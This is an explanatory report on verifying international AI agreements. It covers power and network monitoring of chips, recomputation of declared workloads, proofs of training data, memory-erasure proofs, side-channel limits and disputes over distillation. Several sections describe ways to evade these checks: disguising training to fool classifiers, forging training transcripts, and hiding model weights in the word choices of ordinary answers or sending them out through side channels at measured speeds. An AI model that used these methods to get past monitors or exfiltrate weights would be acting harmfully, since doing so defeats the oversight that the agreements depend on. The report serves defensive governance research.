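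The readings also come from the operator's own equipment, so the method works only if the operator cannot change them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest step to recognize, because the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power briefly dips.

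Both teams then tried to disguise training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises that were new to the classifier. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari caught 43 to 87 percent of their hardest cases, in which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. In both experiments the classifier did much better once it had examples of a disguise to learn from, so the headline accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would catch an untested disguise.

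An alternative is to learn what permitted work looks like and investigate everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23 hours of recordings. A monitor that had learned only from inference and idle time flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings of AI training, including disguised training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for 10,000 chips with a monitor each, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would have to look for patterns across many chips.

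The method also depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was easy to notice. A recording contaminated by training is worse, because the monitor may then miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would need to control what the chips do while they record.

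Putting a probe on every chip is a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole building would be enough. They borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint repeating signal even as its frequency drifts. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter only has to take two readings a second. The most successful disguise they tried escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of cases, and in a small test it nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

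These figures are encouraging for such a cheap instrument, but they come from simulated data centers. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of inference and had no real traces to check it against. A real data center might be noisier or follow different patterns.

Memory use is weaker evidence of the type of work. Training has to store the corrections and other working data along with the weights, so it usually needs more memory than inference with the same model. But a busy chatbot can also fill a chip's memory, because it stores data for every open conversation. Rahman and Tajdari found it useful to look at how quickly memory use rises and levels off at the start of a job. Inspectors can also check that memory holds nothing it shouldn't, using a method described in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends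 enough random numbers to fill the entire memory and then asks for them back. If the machine returns them all, it had no room left for anything else. First tests on H200s ran into practical difficulties, and a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

### Where the line blurs

Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what counts as training. The model is doing inference when it attempts its practice tasks, and these attempts can take up most of the computing. If nine-tenths of the chips in such a run produce attempts and the rest update the weights, a sensor on a randomly chosen chip would correctly report inference nine times out of ten.

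An agreement could count the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as part of the training run. The inspector would then have to find out what happened to the text after the chips produced it, which power meters and traffic counters don't record. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that traffic limits may not work against reinforcement learning but leave the analysis to others, a serious gap given how much developers now rely on the method. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on the first and largest stage of training but expected that later agreements might have to cover the other stages and inference.

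The same buildings may also host scientific computing. In a weather simulation, each chip typically calculates one block of the atmosphere and exchanges values with the chips handling neighboring blocks at every time step. A traffic cap strict enough to stop training could therefore stop the simulation too. Power readings look like a more promising way to distinguish training from scientific computing. The runs that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had to process included 65 of scientific computing, along with video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. But these were standard programs on at most eight chips, and none of these experiments included a large simulation spread over a whole data center.

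Some inference also has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read long prompts, and large batches of questions that a company runs overnight to evaluate a model. Even a chip's power management can produce a slow rhythm. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each building, though an operator who knows the list might exploit it.

Permitted training may be the most difficult case. If an agreement bans only runs above a certain size, the inspector can expect to find smaller runs in the same building. Detecting training therefore doesn't show a violation, and the inspector has to know how large each run is. The building's electricity meter can show that a run is under way, but it can't easily show how much of the electricity each run uses.

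### Checking a declared workload

In all these cases, an inspector learns more by checking whether the chips did the particular work that their owner declared. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out the most detailed design for this. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. The design assumes the worst case, in which two rival states trust none of each other's chips.

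Suppose a company declares that a group of a few hundred chips spent last month running a certain chatbot. Under this design, guards and cameras watch the building, and the chips can communicate with the outside only through cables that inspectors have examined. Each cable has a network tap, a device that reads the passing data. The tap calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The company keeps the data and a log of what each part was.

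If the company later edits a conversation in its log, the log will no longer match the hash. But the hash doesn't show whether the original log was true, and the tap captures only what crosses its cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap placed high in a data center's network misses traffic that stays among the machines below it. Data might also leave through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them.

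Next, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data. If it can't, it fails the check. The company doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will pick, so it has to keep an honest record of everything. The verifier learns nothing about the data it didn't pick. It needs more samples to catch a smaller share of false records.

The sampled data then go into a sealed room in the company's own building, where three sets of computers repeat the work. One set belongs to the company, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each runs the declared model on the recorded question and checks whether it produces the recorded answer. The fast AI chips in this room do not have to be trustworthy either. A much simpler device compares their result with the recorded answer, which the chips never receive, so a compromised chip can't just return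 the expected answer. If the three sets agree, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

A match is good evidence that the declared model produced that answer, but it does not show that the agreement permits the model or the use, so the sealed computers must check both separately. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the company may have lied about the model, a software setting may be missing from the log, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because an agreement would soon collapse if every technical fault led to an accusation.

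Without special precautions, results would often fail to match even when nobody had cheated, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. If a calculator keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. In a language model, small differences like this occasionally change the next word, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

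*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by tolerating small differences. It compares each token of the recorded answer with what a trusted copy of the model predicts at that point, instead of expecting the copy to write the same answer independently. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding exactly, which requires the company to log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running. Exact replay is a stricter test, because any tolerance leaves some room for a false declaration. Cankaya has shown that it works for one small model, but the program is not yet efficient.

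Even if every sample matches, the chips may have done other work as well, so the last step is compute accounting. In practice this is harder than subtracting confirmed hours from the total, because AI chips rarely reach full speed. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Suppose the chips could perform 100 units of work a day at full speed and the declared work adds up to 45. The other 55 units may be waiting time or spare capacity that could have been used for undeclared work. To tell which, the verifier has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. A power meter helps, since a waiting chip usually draws less power than a busy one, but Baker and colleagues list the calculation among the unsolved research problems.

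This procedure suits inference best, because the text that enters and leaves a group of chips is a small amount of data and identifies the work well. To check training the same way, inspectors would have to either put the whole training cluster inside the guarded perimeter or tap the very fast links between its chips, perhaps recording only a random sample of the traffic. It is not yet clear whether taps can handle links that fast at an acceptable cost.

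Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the sealed room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the data. These proofs are currently very slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a mid-sized model over about 2,000 tokens.

### Six layers and how ready they are

Network taps are one of six approaches that Baker and colleagues call layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

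| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the code, data and model they ran | Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have built or announced parts of this; not secure enough for rival states |
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between machines, for comparison with declared work | Ordinary taps are on the market; versions for rival states are prototypes |
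| Analog sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and recomputation checks what it was | Experiments on single chips; simulations of whole buildings |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Precedents exist; could begin without new technology |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Precedents exist; could begin without new technology |
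| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists |

The features inside the chips would reveal the most, since the other methods measure the work from outside. These features are also the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this type in 2024, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. In the worst case, states would have to replace millions of chips. Most of the recent work concerns taps and meters because they can be added to existing machines.

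Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which may be a slight overstatement. Taps and sensors both rely on secure computers to repeat the work, so a flaw in those computers could weaken both layers. The three layers that depend on people don't have this problem and are the closest to ready, but no one can estimate their detection rates in advance.

### The first pilots

Two companies began assembling the technical parts into complete systems in 2026. One of them, Amodo Design, is building a recomputation pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200s. It has not reported how well the whole system detects a false declaration. Measurements so far cover only individual parts, and include the two sets of power experiments on single H200s, for which Amodo provided the hardware.

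Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other pilot, which consists of two servers with eight H100s each in a government-funded research institute. The servers continue their normal work while the equipment tests claims about where the chips are, whether they do the jobs on a signed list, and which model they have loaded. The institute's own specialists will attack the system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This arrangement is sensible because in most of the experiments above, the same people designed both the detector and the disguises.

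Lucid has not yet published results, but it aims to detect any unauthorized movement of the chips and any network traffic above the approved level, and to estimate computing work from power draw with an error of at most 10 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough for a large training run. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many chips, but an error that affects all of them in the same way would not.

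Lucid Computing gives the project 18 months and does not claim that the result will be fit for a treaty. It cites a progress report by Amodo that rates the security of the recomputation servers, the safe installation of taps and the physical protection of the equipment as not on track. Attack tests of recomputation had not started. Lucid calls the step from two servers to a hundred thousand chips "unsolved" and expects the hardest part to be installing so many devices and making sure that each one is connected correctly.

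## Can it be shown what a model was trained on?

Agreements may restrict what a model is trained on as well as how many chips are used to train it. Governments could ban training on data about dangerous pathogens, cap the total compute used to train a model, or forbid a company to train on the outputs of a rival's model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require states to report all the code and data for large training runs in advance, with an estimate of the FLOP. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute for general-purpose models with systemic risk. But regulators have only the developers' own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

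A developer might make three claims about its training data: that it used certain data, that it used nothing else, and that the data are harmless. The first requires evidence that the developer used those data, and the second requires ruling out every other source. The third is partly a prediction about what a model will learn from the data, so even a complete and accurate list may not be enough to show that they are harmless.

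### A record of the training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out the basic method. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier repeats only a few segments of the run, because a government that repeated every model's run in full would need as much compute as all the developers combined. For each segment, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding makes the two differ slightly even if the transcript is accurate, so the verifier allows a tolerance, set relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

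The verifier can check the other segments with a test that uses less compute. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures the advantage by subtracting the model's prediction error on the text from its average error on texts that the developer kept out of training. If the model trained on the text between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, the advantage should jump at the ninth. Testing 1 percent of the data is enough, and this takes about 1.3 percent of the original run's compute.

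A dishonest developer might still invent an innocent training history that ends in the same weights. It could claim that training began close to those weights, or craft data that push the model toward them. To prevent this, the protocol derives both the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Any change to the data changes both, so the developer can't design data for a known point in the run.

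Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 18 segments. They caught a transcript that joined two separate runs, because the weights jumped at the join and the later model showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. The memorization test also caught invented checkpoints and flagged segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data it claimed to have used.

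Undeclared data are harder to detect, since the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 percent of one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy. But a modest addition in a few segments would escape. If the weights show nothing unusual and the verifier repeats two of the 18 segments at random, the chance of picking at least one with added data is 76 percent if the developer added data to nine segments, but 11 percent if the developer added data to only one.

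The method also doesn't detect small direct changes to the weights, which can install hidden behavior. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the run has started. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which a rival state would be very unlikely to accept without the kind of sealed room Cankaya proposes for recomputation.

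A developer could also try to cheat within the tolerance. In a forging attack, the developer replaces a forbidden batch of data in its transcript with a permitted one that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. Researchers had demonstrated this on small networks by 2022. Choi and colleagues argue that their fixed data order rules it out. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that current attacks are easy to detect because the weight changes don't match closely enough. A better attack might escape detection, though, and Baker and colleagues still list detecting data and code designed to fool partial repetition as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that proofs of this kind need further research and development.

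### Testing the model without records

Without a transcript, a verifier can test the model. A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to the text's words. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its test, set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unseen texts, found about 22 percent of the Wikipedia passages that the models had trained on, and 14 percent of the posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. It found only 10 percent of the posts after they had been paraphrased.

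These rates might be enough for a large collection, but only if the 5 percent rate applies to the documents in it. An inspector who tested 1,000 forbidden documents would then expect about 220 flags if the model had trained on all of them and about 50 if it had trained on none. The inspector doesn't know whether the rate applies, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can find out, because that would require retraining the model without the documents.

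Ke and colleagues' results may also overstate how well the tests work. In the two collections above, the unseen texts are newer than the training texts, so a test may partly be detecting age. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training more than 4,000 models on random halves of the same data. They measured how often a test scores a training text higher than an unseen one, which would happen half the time by guessing. For their largest model, with a billion weights, the figure was 55 percent, and it stayed below 70 percent for every model that went through its data once in the usual way. Repetition makes detection easier. When a smaller model went through half the data twice instead of all of it once, the figure rose from 62 to 74 percent.

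A positive result may also be wrong. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag text that closely resembles the training data but was not part of it. A developer accused of using a banned paper could answer that the model was instead trained on a permitted article about it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that data owners can get better evidence by planting marks in their data beforehand. Suppose the owner picks one of 1,000 random strings, puts it in the data and keeps the other 999 private. If a model did not train on the data, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will assign the planted string a higher probability than all the others. A company could hide such marks in its chatbot's answers to detect a rival that trains on them. The method can't be used for data that are already public, but a model that reproduces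 long passages word for word also provides strong evidence.

### Ruling out other data

None of these tests can show that a developer used nothing else. A test that finds 22 percent of training texts misses the rest, and inspectors can only test texts they have. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats how to show that a model did not use a given dataset as a separate research problem.

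The verifier therefore has to account for everything that reached the chips. The verifier could use the timestamped hashes proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to check whether the declared dataset accounts for the traffic into the data center. Data already on the disks when monitoring begins would need a separate check. The developer could also copy the finished weights to another site and continue training there, so the verifier would have to confirm that the model in use is the one at the end of the transcript.

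Even a complete record of a training run may leave out most of a model's history, because many companies start from an existing model and train it further. A company that spends a week adapting a downloaded model can document that week perfectly without knowing what data the original developer used. Choi and colleagues' formula solves this problem for models that start from random weights. Most older models have no suitable record, and nobody can create one now. An agreement would probably have to list those models and accept them as they are, much as it would have to accept an uncertain number of older chips.

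Synthetic data, which is written by other models, also has an unknown history. Suppose one model is trained on forbidden biological data and writes a million pages of lessons, and a company trains a second model on those pages. The company's transcript would be accurate and would contain none of the forbidden files. To discover the connection, the verifier would need to know which model wrote the pages and what that model was trained on, which might include text written by a third model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines proofs of training with records of where the data came from, but notes that such records are ambiguous or missing for many widely used datasets.

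Reinforcement learning poses the same difficulty, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recording the random numbers used in each attempt, so that a verifier can reproduce it. They would begin with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed rule can score. If another model does the scoring, the verifier also needs a record of how that model was trained.

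### Judging whether the data are harmless

Even if the verifier has a complete list and can trace every file, a large training set contains far too much text for people to read, so a program has to sort it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose agreeing on a public classifier and using a random sample to show that it would flag less than a certain share of the data. If it flags none of 10,000 sampled documents, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that it would flag fewer than 0.03 percent of the whole set. In a set of a billion documents, that could still be almost 300,000. Running the classifier on every document would remove the sampling error, but not the classifier's mistakes.

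A classifier also judges documents one at a time, while a model can combine facts from many of them. And developers can write harmful data that pass a safety screen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) demonstrates a related attack on decision trees, a much simpler type of model. The researchers constructed training data that made a model treat different groups almost equally on the auditor's examples but very unequally in use. The gap between the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from close to 0 in the audit to close to 1 afterward. The attack depends on knowing some of the auditor's examples, so the auditor should choose them only after the developer has committed to a model.

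### Proof without disclosure

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had followed its declared procedure on a dataset with a particular hash, without revealing the data. The verifier would need a separate proof about the dataset's contents to learn whether it includes forbidden material.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as early prototypes. The obstacle is the time they take. One system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network (Liang, Guo and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT*, 2026), and a large language model may need 100,000 steps or more. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take about two minutes to prove, but the proof doesn't show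 what the model was trained on.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to verify a training run by checking random samples of its computation. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of its training plan, dataset and starting weights. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, and network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. Once nobody can change this record, the verifier reveals which steps it will check, and which numbers within them. The developer runs those steps again and proves that the numbers follow from the data and weights it committed to.

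Sampling makes the proof roughly 100,000 times cheaper. If 1 percent of the entries in a large table of results are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99 to the power of 4,605, or about one in 10²⁰. The paper estimates the following costs for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Slower training, plus hashing | $2–10 million |
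| Proof of one complete training step | $14,000 (seven hours on 1,024 chips) |
| About 10,600 checks of varying depth, including ten complete steps | $326,000 |
| Checks for a compute limit only | $15,000–25,000 |

Most of the overhead comes from making the chips round numbers in exactly the same way every time. The researchers measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight chips with a much smaller model. They have estimated the overhead of the proofs themselves but have not yet tested that estimate.

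Checking a compute limit takes little work because a large violation is hard to hide. Each proof includes a running total of FLOP. To exceed the limit secretly, the developer has to use a larger model, more steps or more data than it declared. A larger model doesn't match the shape of the committed weights, and extra steps produce extra traffic, which the taps count. If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half the steps contain undeclared texts, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding one. For 10 percent more data, the verifier needs 49 checks for the same chance. However, the total starts at zero even if the starting weights come from earlier training, and the researchers can't yet prove where those weights came from.

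A ban on particular data is much harder to verify this way, because a violation can be small. Suppose a run uses 15 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps. Each step contains 150 million tokens, enough for thousands of scientific papers. If the developer puts forbidden papers in just one step and the verifier checks 1,000 steps at random, the chance of finding them is 1 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. This seems optimistic, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if they fail to produce one. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and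 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Developers of the most advanced models increasingly rely on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs, so even a prototype finished on time would not cover the training runs most likely to worry governments.

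## Can custody and deletion of model weights be proved?

An agreement may also restrict who holds a finished model, for example by requiring a company to keep a dangerous model's weights in one guarded building or to delete them. Arms control has similar rules for nuclear warheads, but inspectors can notice that a stolen warhead is missing, and they can track the material needed to build another. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the file there every day for a year still doesn't know whether other copies exist.

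A company might have to show that it holds the weights at a certain site, that no copy has left the site, or that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors can largely check what a site holds. To rule out copies elsewhere, they would have to know everything that has left the site since the company made the model.

### Identifying the file

An inspector can identify a weights file by its hash. Cankaya gives an example of a treaty rule requiring developers to register the hash of every checkpoint with an independent body, without revealing the weights. A computer at the site could later hash the stored file and compare the result with the registered hash.

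The hash no longer matches if the company fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further), rounds the weights to save memory, or changes even one of the 70 billion numbers, though the model may behave almost exactly as before. Hashes therefore work well for a list of permitted models, because any file not on the list requires an explanation, but badly for a list of banned models, because a cheater can evade it by changing one number. For a legitimate fine-tuned version, the company could register a new hash with a record of the extra training, and inspectors could repeat parts of that training.

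A matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the chips are running that model. Cankaya suggests requesting randomly chosen pieces of the data a server should have in memory and timing the responses. A server takes about 0.1 microseconds to read its own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch the data from another server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

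### Proving that a machine is empty

Amodo Design is testing memory wipes in which a machine fills its memory with random data and returns samples on request. These wipes are a type of proof of secure erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) dates the earliest software version of such proofs to 2010 and says they are usually used to clear malware from cheap internet-connected devices.

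Amodo Design calculates that sending enough random data to fill the 500 terabytes in one rack of AI hardware would take two to three hours over an ordinary data-center link. Its engineers instead send a short starting number, from which the machine computes the random data. A cheater could leave some memory unfilled, keep the weights there and recompute the missing data when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, the method makes each sampled value depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and the verifier sets a short deadline for the response. In Amodo's tests, the processor could compute about 41,000 hashes within the one-millisecond deadline, but recreating a missing value would have taken at least 65,536 hashes.

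Amodo estimates from measurements on H200s that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Including the disks could raise that to more than 24 hours. The AI company also has to wipe all connected machines at once, or it could move the weights from one to another just ahead of the wipe. Some memory can't be wiped because it has to hold the software that does the wiping. Amodo hopes to keep this below about a gigabyte. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, so if every machine kept a gigabyte, the company could hide a complete copy across 70 machines.

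Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that most software proofs of memory erasure fail if another device can answer for the one under test. Their own protocols allow an outside helper if its connection is slow, but they give a weaker guarantee. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example for a tiny device in which the guarantee covers 90 percent of the memory. On a large AI server, the remaining 10 percent could hold a whole model. These methods also aren't designed to prevent forensic recovery of old data, so inspectors may prefer to watch the company shred disks that held banned weights.

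Even a perfect wipe clears only the machines that take part, so it does not rule out a copy on a portable drive in an employee's desk or a backup in another country. Inspectors could confirm that the last copy is gone only if they had guarded the building since before the training run, established that no copy had left, and then had the company wipe or destroy every device inside. No existing model has been guarded this way, so a company ordered to delete one today could not prove that it had complied, even if it had.

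### Limiting what leaves the building

To show that no copy of the weights has left a data center, a verifier can try to limit how fast data could leak out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes that network taps monitor the official cables and examines how much data could escape by other routes. The example is again a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it would take about three and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

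Without defenses, data can leave much faster. Except for the example limit, the speeds below come from experiments that MIRI collected, and the times are calculated from the speeds.

| Hidden route | Speed | Time to move 70 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Software that varies a processor's power draw, read from the power line | 1 kilobit per second | 18 years |
| MIRI's example limit | 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years |
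| Radio signals from memory chips, through 15 centimeters of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 65 days |
| Ultrasound through air, over 6 meters | 180 kilobits per second | 36 days |
| Vibrations through 6 centimeters of steel | 17 megabits per second | 9 hours |

MIRI proposes slowing these routes with metal enclosures, filters on the power cables, and jammers that drown out hidden signals, and using sensors and surprise inspections to look for transmitters. A channel's range of frequencies and the strength of its signal relative to the noise set a firm limit on how fast it can carry data. In a band one gigahertz wide, a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise can carry no more than one kilobit per second. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over much of the relevant frequency range.

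The study estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers they protect. That estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system and had specialists attack it. The limit on outgoing data would also have to hold for the building as a whole. If 100 enclosures each leaked 5 kilobits per second and each sent a different part of the model, a 70-gigabyte file would be out in 13 days. Guards would still have to search everyone who leaves, since a file that size fits on a memory card.

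### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A data center that serves customers has to send them the model's answers, and someone who controls its servers could hide the model's weights in those answers. At many points in a sentence, several next words are plausible, so a thief can encode data in the choice of word. The text still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A model normally picks among likely words using random numbers that a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. A trusted server with the seed can rerun a sample of the answers and check which word should have come next at each point. Rounding errors cause some innocent differences, so a thief can avoid detection only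 by hiding data within those. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers. If a data center sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 percent in its summary and 0.01 percent in the main text, a large difference for a service with millions of users.

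*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method with a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first highly suspicious word. The rule raised false alarms on nearly all honest traffic and completely missed one of the two types of attack tested. The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence over time, so this rule may not be the best version of its method. But false alarms are a real difficulty, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one word that the trusted server did not reproduce.

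Their own monitor adds up evidence over many answers, giving more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. Its threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, provided that honest traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic. In tests on four models, it caught a thief who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could change words only where two options were almost tied. On one Qwen model, the monitor missed this thief in streams of 250 answers at every speed tested, up to 0.03 bits per token.

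Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think such rates may slow the theft of a whole model enough, though not the theft of a short secret such as a password. Whether they are right about the model depends on how much text leaves the building. At 0.03 bits per token, a 70-gigabyte file needs roughly 18 trillion tokens. If accomplices received every answer, 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second would take about ten months to send the file, and 10,000 such chips would take about two days. A real thief would probably receive only a small share of the answers, so the theft would take longer, and a monitor might gather enough evidence in that time to raise the alarm.

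Both papers treat the model's owner as the victim, but under an agreement the owner may be the one cheating. The verifier would then need its own assurance that the log, the seeds and the trusted server are genuine. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that no hidden routes like those in the table exist, so their method and MIRI's depend on each other.

### Copying the ability without the file

A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a strong model, the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Distillation can't reproduce all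 of the teacher's abilities, and the student still needs chips to train and run. But the monitors described above would not detect distillation, because every answer is exactly what the teacher should have produced.

The United States and China were already arguing over distillation when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published more detailed accusations in September 2026. In a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of this extraction and to the breach of the American companies' terms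 of use.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Its Foreign Ministry called them unfounded, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, complains that the advisory contained no evidence.

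The advisory is specific about which company used which models, but it gives outsiders little they can use to check those claims. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The mismatch may come from a careless date and doesn't show that the accusation is false, but a verifier would have to resolve such discrepancies before judging compliance.

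An American company can see that a group of accounts asks an unusual number of questions. To prove distillation, it also has to show who was behind the accounts and that the answers ended up in a particular model's training data. Planting marks in the answers could help the company trace them to that data. It is harder still to establish how much the model gained from the answers. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chips matter too. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

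### Weights that anyone can download

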